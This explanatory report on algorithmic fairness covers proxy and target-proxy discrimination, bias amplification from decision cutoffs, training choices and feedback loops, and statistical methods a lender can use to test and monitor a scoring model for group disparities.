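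In all these cases the proxy is an input, but a model can also discriminate through its target proxy, the measurable outcome that developers train it to predict in place of the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analysed the best-known example, an American algorithm for choosing patients to receive extra care. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

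Cost understated the medical needs of Black patients, who received less treatment and so generated lower costs on average than other equally sick patients. It had seemed a reasonable substitute for need because sick people usually need more treatment and hospitals already have the bills. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* lists several likely reasons for the gap, including lower incomes, difficulty reaching care, and biased treatment that reduces patients' trust in doctors.

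Obermeyer and colleagues compared risk scores with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and flagged those from the 55th to the 96th percentile for a doctor to consider. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, Black patients at the 97th percentile had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those identified automatically, and the researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5 per cent without the bias.

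A standard accuracy check would not have revealed this bias. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the algorithm was well calibrated for predicting cost. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with the number of illnesses patients had.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the finding. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted costs with predicted health. This reduced the bias by 84 per cent in one example, according to the paper as quoted in GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sells the algorithm, to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the model was "highly predictive of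 cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true but did not answer the criticism, because hospitals were using predicted cost to decide who needed care.

*Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in December two US senators asked federal agencies and the five largest health insurers what they were doing about biased algorithms. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, now prohibits healthcare providers from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age and similar attributes. The general prohibition could cover a badly chosen target for the model to predict, but a provider that searched only for such inputs could overlook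 that problem.

Checking a prediction target for bias does not always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets, and identified the least biased of the three using 3 per cent of the available data, a sample of 1,024 patients with equal numbers of Black and white people.

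### Why more data can make a target proxy worse

When a model is trained to predict a proxy, adding an input can worsen its estimates of the outcome the proxy stands for, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers often include every input they have because they assume useless ones do no harm. In the paper's example, a model predicts future arrests to estimate who will commit crimes. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there was more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to offend again, but may still be more likely to be arrested again. In that case, adding the neighbourhood to the model improves its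 predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of models, developers should leave out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, its relationships with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs. Developers can calculate the relationship with the proxy from their data, but they usually have to make assumptions about the relationship with the true outcome because they lack records of that outcome.

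The researchers also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. Both models predicted cost, one from all 150 inputs and the other from the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. For programmes of every size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. Hospitals that have only cost records may therefore improve both accuracy and fairness by using fewer inputs.

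The lender would face the same problem if it trained its model to predict which borrowers its staff had referred to debt collectors instead of which borrowers defaulted. If staff referred late payers in postcode X sooner than late payers elsewhere, the postcode would predict referrals even if people there repaid just as often.

### The Earnest settlement

A Massachusetts case involved both an input and a target. On 10 July 2025, the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement over a student lender's use of AI models and other practices, according to Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) of the law firm Paul Hastings. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office names the lender as Earnest, which denies the allegations and did not admit to breaking the law.

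Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the "cohort default rate", a government figure for how often borrowers from a particular college or university default. The rate describes other people who went to the same institution, not the applicant. The attorney general alleged that its use made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. The model was a scorecard, and people at Earnest, rather than an algorithm, chose its inputs and weights based on what they expected to predict default.

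The document alleges unequal outcomes but does not explain why the default rate predicted repayment, if it did, so it is unclear whether this was proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's narrower sense. Earnest could have found the disparity through testing either way, but the attorney general alleged that the company never tested its models for such effects.

Earnest launched loans for new students in 2019, and the attorney general alleged that it designed the model for these loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the model's target was the company's past decisions rather than borrowers' repayment. A model trained this way can reproduce the effect of the default rate even after developers remove the rate from its inputs, because it learns from decisions that relied on the rate.

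The settlement bars Earnest from using the cohort default rate or a school's rank in any current or future model, and requires it to test its lending models for unfair outcomes every year. The annual tests are probably the stronger safeguard, because a newly fitted model could rely more heavily on a permitted input that carries similar information to the banned ones. The type of degree, which Earnest's models also used, may be one such input.

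## How a model makes a group disparity larger than the one in its data

A model that learns from unequal data usually produces unequal outputs. Sometimes its outputs are more unequal than the data, which researchers call bias amplification. A lender can cause this even when its labels are correct and its estimates are accurate, by turning the estimates into yes-or-no decisions.

### How a cutoff turns 6 points into 60

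Take the same 1,000 applicants as before, with 80 per cent of group A in postcode X and 80 per cent of group B in postcode Y. This time X is the safer postcode. In both groups, 55 per cent of applicants from X would repay, compared with 45 per cent from Y. The repayment rates of the two groups are therefore:

Group A: 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53%

Group B: 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 45% = 47%

Suppose the model correctly estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from postcode alone. Its estimates average 53 per cent for group A and 47 per cent for group B, which only reproduces the 6-point gap in the data. The lender then approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay. Everybody in X is approved and nobody in Y, so the approval rate is 80 per cent for group A and 20 per cent for group B, a gap of 60 points.

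The cutoff widens the gap by turning a small difference in probability into opposite decisions. The gap would disappear with a cutoff of 40 per cent, because the lender would approve everyone, or 60 per cent, because it would refuse everyone. With the 50 per cent cutoff, most of the reliable borrowers the lender refuses are in group B. It approves 220 of the 265 people in group A who would repay (83 per cent), but only 55 of the 235 in group B (23 per cent).

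Other rules give different gaps with the same applicants:

| Rule | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if repayment is likelier than not | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Rank applicants and approve the best 250, drawing lots between equals | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Rank applicants and approve the best 750, drawing lots between equals | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Approve each applicant with a probability equal to the estimate | 53% | 47% | 6 points |
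| Keep the 50% cutoff but add an individual check that is right 80% of the time | 51.8% | 48.2% | 3.6 points |

Ranking still amplifies the disparity, because everyone in X comes before anyone in Y. The lottery in the fourth row doesn't, but it makes slightly fewer correct decisions (50.5 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the cutoff). The lender could avoid both amplification and a lottery by offering different amounts. If it offered $5,500 to applicants in X and $4,500 to those in Y, the average offer would be $5,300 in group A and $4,700 in group B, the same ratio as the repayment rates.

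Better information about individuals helps most. Suppose the lender checks bank statements, and the check correctly identifies 80 per cent of those who would repay and 80 per cent of those who would default, in both postcodes. An applicant from Y who passes then has a 77 per cent chance of repaying, while one from X who fails has a 23 per cent chance, so the postcode no longer determines the outcome of any application. In this example, any check that is right more than 55 per cent of the time would outweigh the postcode, although a real check might be less accurate for one group than for the other.

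### Whether amplification is just accurate prediction

The lender could defend the 60-point gap on grounds of accuracy, because no other rule based only on postcode makes more correct decisions than the 50 per cent cutoff. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) proves that when the inputs only weakly predict individual outcomes, the most accurate classifier possible predicts the more common outcome more often than it occurs. If 75 per cent of applicants repay, and the averages for repayers and defaulters are only half a standard deviation apart, the paper's formula implies that the best classifier would approve about 99 per cent. Removing this kind of amplification always makes the predictions less accurate.

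The objection is right about the arithmetic, but the gain in accuracy may be small. Approving everyone would be correct 50 per cent of the time, with no gap in approvals. The cutoff raises accuracy by 5 points and creates a 60-point gap. Choosing the most accurate cutoff also assumes that refusing a good borrower is exactly as bad as lending to a defaulter, and that the lender can't obtain better data. Both are business decisions that the lender could change.

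Some amplification also comes from errors in training, so developers can remove it without losing accuracy. Leino and colleagues traced one such error to weak features, inputs that predict the outcome only slightly, such as having a store card. Stochastic gradient descent, a common training method that adjusts a model's weights in small steps, tends to give these features too much weight when there are too few examples. The excess roughly cancels out if equal numbers of weak features point towards each outcome, but if most point towards the same one, it adds up and the model predicts that outcome too often.

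In simulations with two equally common outcomes, where the best classifier would favour neither, the trained models favoured the one with more weak features. The skew grew with the number of weak features and shrank with more training data.

Leino and colleagues then kept only the most influential features on each side, choosing how many to keep so that accuracy on the training data did not fall. In a neural network that classified celebrity photographs as attractive or not, the skew fell from 7.7 to 0.2 percentage points, and accuracy on new photographs rose from 79.6 to 79.9 per cent. On a prostate dataset, the skew fell from 47.3 to 10 points and accuracy rose from 52.7 to 90.2 per cent. On a colon dataset, the skew fell only from 23.1 to 22.6 points.

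These experiments measured skew between outcomes rather than between groups. But if most of the lender's weak inputs point towards default and are more common in group B, giving them too much weight will hurt group B more. The lender can test this by removing the weak inputs and checking the model on past borrowers it did not train on. If the gap between groups narrows and accuracy holds, the part of the gap that disappeared was not needed for accurate prediction.

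### Measuring amplification

The best-known early measure comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied a model that labels the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33 per cent of the cooking images in the training data, but in only 16 per cent of the model's predictions for cooking. For each activity, the measure is how much the share of the gender that dominates in the training data grows in the predictions. The average across activities was 5 percentage points.

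Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, identified three flaws in this measure:

- **It can miss amplification that affects the other group.** Suppose 40 of 50 people in group A repay, and 10 of 50 in group B. A model that is right about group A but refuses all of group B scores 0.2. A model that is right about group B but approves all of group A scores only 0.033, although it makes the same number of errors in the same direction.
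- **It can pick the wrong group when one is much larger.** Suppose 30 of 90 people in group A repay, and 20 of 30 in group B. Group A supplies most of the repayers, so the measure treats repayment as typical of group A, even though group B repays twice as often. A model that approves all of group B and none of group A scores −0.6, which wrongly suggests that it reduced the bias.
- **It combines two kinds of error.** A model may predict the wrong task because of a person's group, or the wrong group because of the task.

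The third flaw affected a finding about keyboards. Men made up 70 per cent of the people in training images with keyboards and 83 per cent in the predictions. The figure rose because the model too often labelled people as men when there was a keyboard in the picture. Reporting keyboards too often in images of men could also have raised it, but the model reported them too rarely in those images.

The directional measure of Wang and Russakovsky therefore gives two results. Attribute-to-task amplification concerns the effect of a person's group on the predicted outcome. For each group, it subtracts the true rate of the outcome from the predicted rate, reverses the sign if the group has the outcome less often than average, and then averages over the groups. For the lender's cutoff rule, this gives:

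½ × [(80% − 53%) − (20% − 47%)] = 27 points

The gap between the groups grew by 54 points, twice the measure's value, because the measure averages the two changes instead of adding them. Task-to-attribute amplification is the same comparison for predictions of a person's group. It does not apply to the lender's model, which does not predict race.

The choice of cutoff also affects these measures. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on a second set of images, and it labelled 75.6 per cent of people as men, when the true share was 71.2 per cent. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cutoff to remove this excess, which reduced amplification on the original measure from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues had proposed a more elaborate correction, which reduced it only to 0.021.

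A model can score zero and still be unfair. A perfectly accurate model scores zero however unequal its data are, and if the labels reflect past discrimination, the model repeats that discrimination. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, although its rates of false alarms differed between two racial groups. They also found that equally accurate versions of a model can differ considerably in amplification because of random choices in training. The lender therefore needs to train its model several times before it can conclude that one design amplifies bias less than another.

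### Model size, training time and confidence

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues built image datasets with a bias they could control, so that they could test the effect of design choices. They sorted everyday images into two classes and inverted more images in one class than in the other. Inversion thus served as an artificial group that helped to predict the class without causing it.

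Amplification was strongest when the group was easier to recognise than the class. Early in training, the models relied heavily on inversion because it was the quickest way to reduce their errors. They amplified the bias less as they learned to recognise the objects. When the researchers made the class easy to recognise and the group hard, the models reduced the bias early in training. A loan application may resemble the first case, because a postcode is easy to use and a borrower's reliability is hard to judge.

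Mid-sized models amplified bias least. Small models amplified it more because they could learn little beyond the easy signal. Very large models also amplified it more, possibly because they could use group membership to become more confident in predictions they already had right. Overconfidence and amplification rose together among the larger models, but the overall relationship was weak. Beyond a certain dataset size, more training data reduced amplification. Very small datasets also produced little amplification, probably because the models failed to learn the bias.

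The setting that gave the highest accuracy was close but not identical to the one that gave the least amplification. Developers may therefore have to give up a little accuracy to reduce amplification, and they need to know each person's group to find the best compromise. Hall and colleagues tested only two-class image problems with two artificial groups, so their results may not apply to loans.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analyse the problem mathematically, but they define amplification differently. They compare the gap in prediction error between two groups when both share one model with the gap when each group has its own:

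amplification ratio = gap with a shared model ÷ gap with separate models

A ratio above 1 means that sharing a model makes the disparity worse. This can happen even if the groups are equally large and no misleading correlation links group to outcome. In the theory's main test of training time, models with more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples generally amplified the gap, and the effect grew with longer training, while models with fewer parameters generally reduced the gap.

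Sharing one model between groups can also reduce a disparity. In an experiment with red and green handwritten digits, 5 per cent of the red digits and 25 per cent of the green ones had flipped labels. One neural network trained on both colours had a smaller error gap between them than two separate networks, because training on the cleaner red examples also improved its reading of green digits.

These results seem to contradict those of Hall and colleagues, who found strong amplification in small models and early in training. But Hall and colleagues measured how often a model predicts an outcome for each group, while Subramonian and colleagues measured how large its errors are. The theory also assumes linear models and roughly normally distributed data. It is a reason for developers to test several model sizes and training times, but the lender can't use it to choose among them.

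### Recent measurements in language and image models

Generative models also tend to exaggerate differences between groups. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to write more than 1.5 million profiles of imaginary American workers in 41 occupations. The models mostly gave each occupation a single dominant gender. As with the lender's cutoff, a modest majority in the real workforce becomes a near-total one in the profiles.

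Across occupations, the share of white workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Hispanic workers 17 points too high, so not every distortion was an exaggerated stereotype. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore distinguished between a general shift towards or away from a group and the exaggeration of existing differences between occupations.

Newer image models are not consistently less gender-biased. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared images from four versions of Stable Diffusion with US labour statistics for 20 occupations. On average, the images underrepresented women by 27.1 percentage points in version 1.5, 31.2 points in the later SDXL and 20.4 points in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Women are 48 per cent of scientists in the statistics, but 1 to 18 per cent in the images. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that Gen-4 exaggerated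 gender differences the most, while Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 reduced them.

Language models may exaggerate group differences most when asked to describe how other people think. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini predicted how members of various social groups would respond to a task. A classifier could identify the group from these predictions with over 90 per cent accuracy in several domains, far more accurately than from real people's answers. When the model answered directly in the role of an individual, the classifier did little better than chance in most domains.

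The studies of occupations compare models' output with the workforce, not with the training data, so they can't show whether the models enlarged a bias or copied it. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examined Stable Diffusion's training images and at first found amplification. But many training captions mentioned gender, while the test prompts did not. When the researchers generated images from the training captions, amplification was minimal.

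Settings chosen after training also affect the size of the disparity. Stable Diffusion creates an image by removing noise in steps. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, asked one version for a portrait of a lawyer and changed only the number of steps. The share of images with the stereotypical gender ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent. In smaller models with known training data, changing how closely the image follows the request could move the bias below or above the level in the data. A published amplification figure therefore applies to a model with particular settings, just as the lender's 60-point gap applies to a particular cutoff.

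### When decisions determine the next dataset

The lender's decisions also affect the training data for its next model, because refused applicants never get a label. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) calls this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it in bail decisions, where courts never learn what a detained defendant would have done if released.

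Under the 50 per cent cutoff, the lender makes no loans in postcode Y. If the repayment rate there rose from 45 to 60 per cent, the lender's records would not show the change, and it would keep refusing 80 per cent of group B. Its accuracy on the loans it did make would look the same. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers the further complication that a lending policy can change how people behave. For example, residents of Y might stop applying.

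Records of accepted applicants can also make lending look safer than it is. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) used data from the German lender Kreditech, which had given some customers loans without scoring them. These customers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of applicants accepted in the usual way. Lenders sometimes estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found that this improves scoring models only modestly, and that correcting how lenders evaluate their models is more promising. Lenders can get direct evidence by approving a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse, though this leads to some extra defaults.

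Feedback can also make a disparity grow without limit. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled a police department that sends one officer to one of two areas each day. Their simplest model makes four assumptions:

- The chance of sending the officer to an area equals its share of all recorded crimes.
- Only crimes that the officer discovers enter the records.
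- The records are simple counts, with no adjustment for how often the officer visited.
- Each visit uncovers a crime with a fixed probability that reflects the area's true crime rate.

Suppose this probability is 10 per cent in area A and 11 per cent in area B. If s is B's current share of the records, its expected share of new records is:

0.11s ÷ [0.11s + 0.10(1 − s)]

When B has 50 per cent of the records, it receives about 52.4 per cent of the new ones. At 60 per cent it receives 62.3 per cent, and at 90 per cent it receives 90.8 per cent. Because B's share of new records always exceeds its share of existing ones, its overall share keeps rising, and in the long run the officer goes only to B. Even if the true rates are equal, the shares don't tend towards equality, and a department that starts with one recorded crime in each area is equally likely to end up with any split.

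Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues estimated drug crime in two areas of Oakland, California, and calculated that the first should receive 56.7 per cent of patrols. When the simulation used only crimes that officers discovered, the department eventually sent every patrol to the first area. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, their formula gives about 60 per cent, which is much closer but still too high.

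A police department can correct for how often officers visit each area. If they spend 90 per cent of their time in area A and the rest in area B, the department can randomly discard 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. When the researchers did this in a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing system, its predictions fluctuated around the correct shares. But they assumed that reported and discovered crimes reflect true crime rates. If residents of one area report fewer crimes, or officers there record more of what they find, the correction may not work.

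The lender's model is less prone to runaway growth because it estimates the share of loans that borrowers repay rather than the number. Making more loans in postcode X does not in itself raise the repayment rate there. A new model trained to predict the lender's own past approvals would be closer to the police example, because each approval in X would count as evidence for approving more people there.

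## Testing for proxies and monitoring outcomes by group

A lender can test its scoring model for proxy bias in five steps:

1. Predict applicants' race from the model's inputs.
2. Find out which inputs influence decisions.
3. Compare approval and error rates between groups.
4. Search for a model that is about as accurate but less unequal.
5. Repeat the comparisons on live decisions.

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 80 per cent of group A live in postcode X and 80 per cent of group B live in postcode Y. The lender approves everyone in X, where 55 per cent would repay, and nobody in Y, where 45 per cent would.

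### Finding the inputs that carry race and affect decisions

First, staff train a separate model to predict race from the scoring model's inputs and test it on applicants it has not seen. It would be right about 80 per cent of the time from the postcode alone. When one group is much larger, AUROC is a better measure than accuracy, because a model that always guessed the larger group would be right most of the time. Staff should give the model all the inputs together, because some combinations reveal race when the individual inputs do not. They can then remove inputs one at a time to see which ones the prediction depends on.

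Predicting race accurately from a model's inputs shows only that the inputs contain information about race. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues point out in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) that banning every set of inputs that can predict a protected attribute would rule out most machine-learning models.

To find out which inputs affect decisions, staff can shuffle one input, such as the postcode, among applicants at random, keep the other inputs the same and count the decisions that change. The lender's rule depends only on the postcode, so shuffling it changes about half the decisions. With a more complex model, staff should also shuffle related inputs together. If the model uses both the postcode and the distance to the nearest branch, shuffling only one may change few decisions because the other carries much the same information.

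### Three tests of the same postcode

Datta and colleagues combine these two steps. They define proxy use as a component of a model's calculation that is strongly associated with a protected attribute and also influences the output. Their strictest version requires the component and the attribute to predict each other perfectly. The lender's postcode doesn't meet that requirement, because 200 of the 1,000 applicants live where the other group predominates, but Datta and colleagues call the requirement too strong in practice.

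A graded version needs a measure of association. One option is to divide the information two variables share by the information they contain together, which gives a number from 0 to 1. For postcode and group, it is 0.16. The postcode has some association with race and a large influence on decisions, so it is a proxy unless the lender requires a stronger association. Datta and colleagues leave people to judge whether a particular proxy use is acceptable, since a business need may justify it.

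The lending company Upstart describes a different test in *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*. The test measures how well an input predicts default or early repayment, first among all applicants and then within each demographic group. An input that loses most of its predictive power within the groups may be a proxy. In Upstart's example, people named James and Mary repay less often than people named Michael and Jessica, but only because they tend to be older, so the names predict nothing about repayment among people of the same age.

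The postcode variable used by the lender passes this test. Applicants in X repay 10 percentage points more often than those in Y, both overall and within each group. The correlation between postcode and repayment falls from 0.10 overall to 0.08 within groups, because most people in each group live in the same postcode.

The simplest test looks only at outcomes. The selection-rate ratio divides the approval rate of the less favoured group by that of the more favoured one:

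20% ÷ 80% = 0.25

Under the four-fifths guideline, a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' approval rates counts as evidence of adverse impact. US agencies adopted the guideline for hiring in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and lenders can also use it as a rough benchmark. If group A's approval rate is 80 per cent, group B's must be at least 64 per cent to meet it.

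| Test | Result for the postcode | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Association and influence | Predicts group 80% of the time; shuffling it changes half of decisions | Proxy |
| Prediction inside each group | The 10-point difference in repayment remains | Not a proxy |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.25 | Far below the guideline |

### Why the verdicts differ

The tests disagree because they use different definitions of proxy discrimination. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) breaks the definitions in earlier research into seven elements, five of which hold for the lender's postcode.

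| Element | Meaning | Does it hold here? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The postcode can predict race | Yes, to a degree |
| Proxy use | The postcode influences decisions | Yes |
| Target unused | The model does not use race itself | Yes |
| Bottom-line impact | Decisions differ by race | Yes |
| Consequential use | Using the postcode causes that difference | Yes |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the postcode because it tracks race | No, it predicts repayment equally well inside each group |
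| Substitution | The model uses the postcode because it cannot use race | No, race would add nothing to the prediction |

Datta and colleagues' definition requires both capacity and use. Tschantz reads the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) as also requiring an impact before it brings a case. Prince and Schwarcz's narrower definition corresponds to capacity-induced use, and Upstart's test comes closest to this definition.

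Upstart's test can give the opposite result for the same postcodes if the pattern of defaults changes. If members of group A defaulted more often wherever they lived, and the postcode itself made no difference, the postcode would still predict default among all applicants but not within either group, so the test would flag it.

The selection-rate ratio can miss a proxy. In an example from Datta and colleagues, a bank approves keen applicants from mostly white postcodes, but from mostly Black postcodes it approves only applicants with little interest in a loan, who are less likely to accept one. If half the applicants in each area are keen, the approval rates are equal and the ratio is 1. To find this proxy, the lender has to look inside the model, which it can do with its own scoring model but usually not with a hosted one.

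Tschantz concludes that no single definition is clearly right and that the term covers a cluster of related concerns. The lender should therefore not treat a pass on the within-group test as clearance. A pass suggests that the postcode contains real information about repayment, but it does not show that this information justifies a 60-point gap in approvals.

### Comparing error rates as well as approvals

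Approval rates don't show who bears the model's mistakes. The lender's rule gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 80% | 20% |
| Repayers whom the lender refuses | 17% | 77% |
| Defaulters whom the lender approves | 77% | 17% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 55% | 55% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 55% |

By the last two measures, the rule treats the groups identically. By the two error rates, it is much harsher on group B. The lender can't fix this by asking for equality on every measure, because the measures depend on one another. If p is the share of a group that would repay, and v is the share of its approved applicants who repay, then:

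share of defaulters approved = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × share of repayers approved

If p differs between groups, a model that has the same v and approves the same share of repayers in each group must approve different shares of defaulters, unless it approves none. The lender therefore has to choose which measure matters most, preferably before seeing the results. For an applicant, the most serious mistake is probably being refused a loan they would have repaid. To measure how often this happens, the lender needs outcomes for people the model would refuse, which it can get, for example, by approving a small random sample of them anyway.

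### How many applicants a comparison needs

A 60-point gap is obvious in a small sample, but smaller gaps are not. Suppose the true approval rates are 50 and 45 per cent. The number of applicants needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

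Having more applicants in the larger group helps only to a limited extent. Even with unlimited data on group A, the lender would need about 780 applicants from group B to reliably detect a gap of 5 points. With only 200 from group B, it could reliably detect a gap of about 10 points.

The four-fifths guideline ignores sample size. With 50 applicants in each group and a true approval rate of 50 per cent in both, the ratio would still fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. Conversely, approval rates of 50 and 45 per cent pass with a ratio of 0.9, even when each group has 10,000 applicants and chance could not plausibly explain the gap. The lender should report the ratio together with the gap and its margin of error.

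### Small and overlapping groups

Comparing one attribute at a time can hide a disparity. For example, the lender might approve 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women in group A, but 40 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women in group B. If the four subgroups are equally large, men, women, group A and group B all have an approval rate of 50 per cent.

Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 subgroups, so the lender would need 62,400 applicants to have 1,560 in each. With 40 tests at the 5 per cent level, it should also expect about two false alarms even if no disparity exists. The lender can reduce false alarms by dividing 5 per cent by 40 and raising an alarm only when a gap that large would arise by chance less than 0.125 per cent of the time, but then small subgroups need even more data.

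A better plan is to choose a few combinations in advance, based on past complaints or known problems, and to combine several months of decisions for the smallest groups. Statisticians can also fit a model that pulls each small group's estimate towards the average, with a stronger pull for groups with less data. This steadies the estimates but can hide a group that fares unusually badly. For very small groups, reading individual refusals may be more informative than any percentage.

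### When the lender does not know applicants' race

American lenders often lack the data for these comparisons because the rules generally bar them from asking about race outside mortgage lending. The exception is a self-test, but under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lenders can't use information in credit decisions if they may obtain it only for a self-test.

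The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Upstart uses. BISG starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts it by how common each group is where the applicant lives. Suppose 70 per cent of people with a certain surname belong to group A. Someone with that name in postcode Y has odds of

(0.70 ÷ 0.30) × (0.20 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.58

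of belonging to group A, a probability of 37 per cent. In postcode X, the same person would have a probability of 90 per cent. The method assumes that, within each group, surname and address are unrelated. It also works poorly for surnames that several groups share, and can misclassify people who take a spouse's name.

How the lender uses these probabilities matters as much as their accuracy. If surnames provided no information about group membership and the lender assigned each person to the more likely group, it would put everyone in X into group A and everyone in Y into group B. The approval rates would appear to be 100 and 0 per cent, a gap of 100 points instead of 60. Counting each person in X as 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B gives the correct rates here, because the decisions depend only on the postcode.

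Weighting by probability can also hide discrimination. Suppose instead that, in both postcodes, the lender approves 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. The true gap is 20 points, but the weighted estimate is 7.2, because everyone in the same postcode gets the same probability of being in group A.

Errors in inferred race weaken the within-group test too. In the case where group A defaults 5 points more often and the postcode is a pure proxy, the postcode has no predictive power within the real groups. But if the lender guesses each applicant's group correctly 80 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to postcode, each inferred group contains members of both real groups. The postcode then keeps about three-quarters of its predictive power within the inferred groups, so a pure proxy could pass the test.

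A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of disparities consistent with the data. Suppose the lender approves 60 per cent of applicants in postcode X and 40 per cent in Y, but knows only how many members of each group live in each postcode.

| Assumption about whom the lender approved | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many of group A as possible | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
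| Both groups equally within each postcode | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| As many of group B as possible | 40% | 60% | −20 points |

The usual estimate is 12 points, but the records are compatible with anything from a 60-point advantage for group A to a 20-point advantage for group B. Adding surnames would narrow the range. Where the law allows it, asking a random sample of applicants their race would narrow it more, if those who decline don't differ much from those who answer.

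### Searching for a less unequal model

If the comparison reveals a gap, the next step is to look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model or rule that meets the lender's business needs about as well with less disparity. For example, adding the bank-statement check described earlier raises accuracy from 55 to 80 per cent and the selection-rate ratio from 0.25 to 0.93.

Usually the improvement is smaller and takes more work to find. Staff can train many versions of a model with different inputs, settings and random starting points, and try several approval cutoffs for each. They should decide beforehand how much accuracy they will give up. Among the models within that limit, they choose one with a smaller gap between groups on the measure that matters most.

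The chosen model will probably look fairer than it is. If 30 models were equally fair and the errors in their measured ratios were independent, the best-looking one would appear about two standard errors fairer than average by chance. Staff therefore need to test the chosen model on applicants whose data they did not use to train the models or choose between them.

### Monitoring live decisions

Test results may not match what happens after release, because staff can override the model and some applicants may withdraw before a decision. The lender should therefore calculate approval rates from final decisions, including overrides, and count withdrawals separately. These figures are available immediately, unlike error rates.

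If 300 members of group B apply each month, collecting 1,560 applications takes more than five months. The lender can publish monthly figures but should base its conclusions on longer periods. Testing every month at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false alarm in 46 per cent of years even with no disparity, so the threshold for monthly alarms should be stricter. The lender should investigate changes in the gap separately, because the mix of applicants may have changed rather than the model.

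### What European law allows

European data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. This restriction made it difficult to check a model for racial bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, took effect in late July 2026 and widened an existing exception to the restriction by adding Article 4a to the EU's AI Act.

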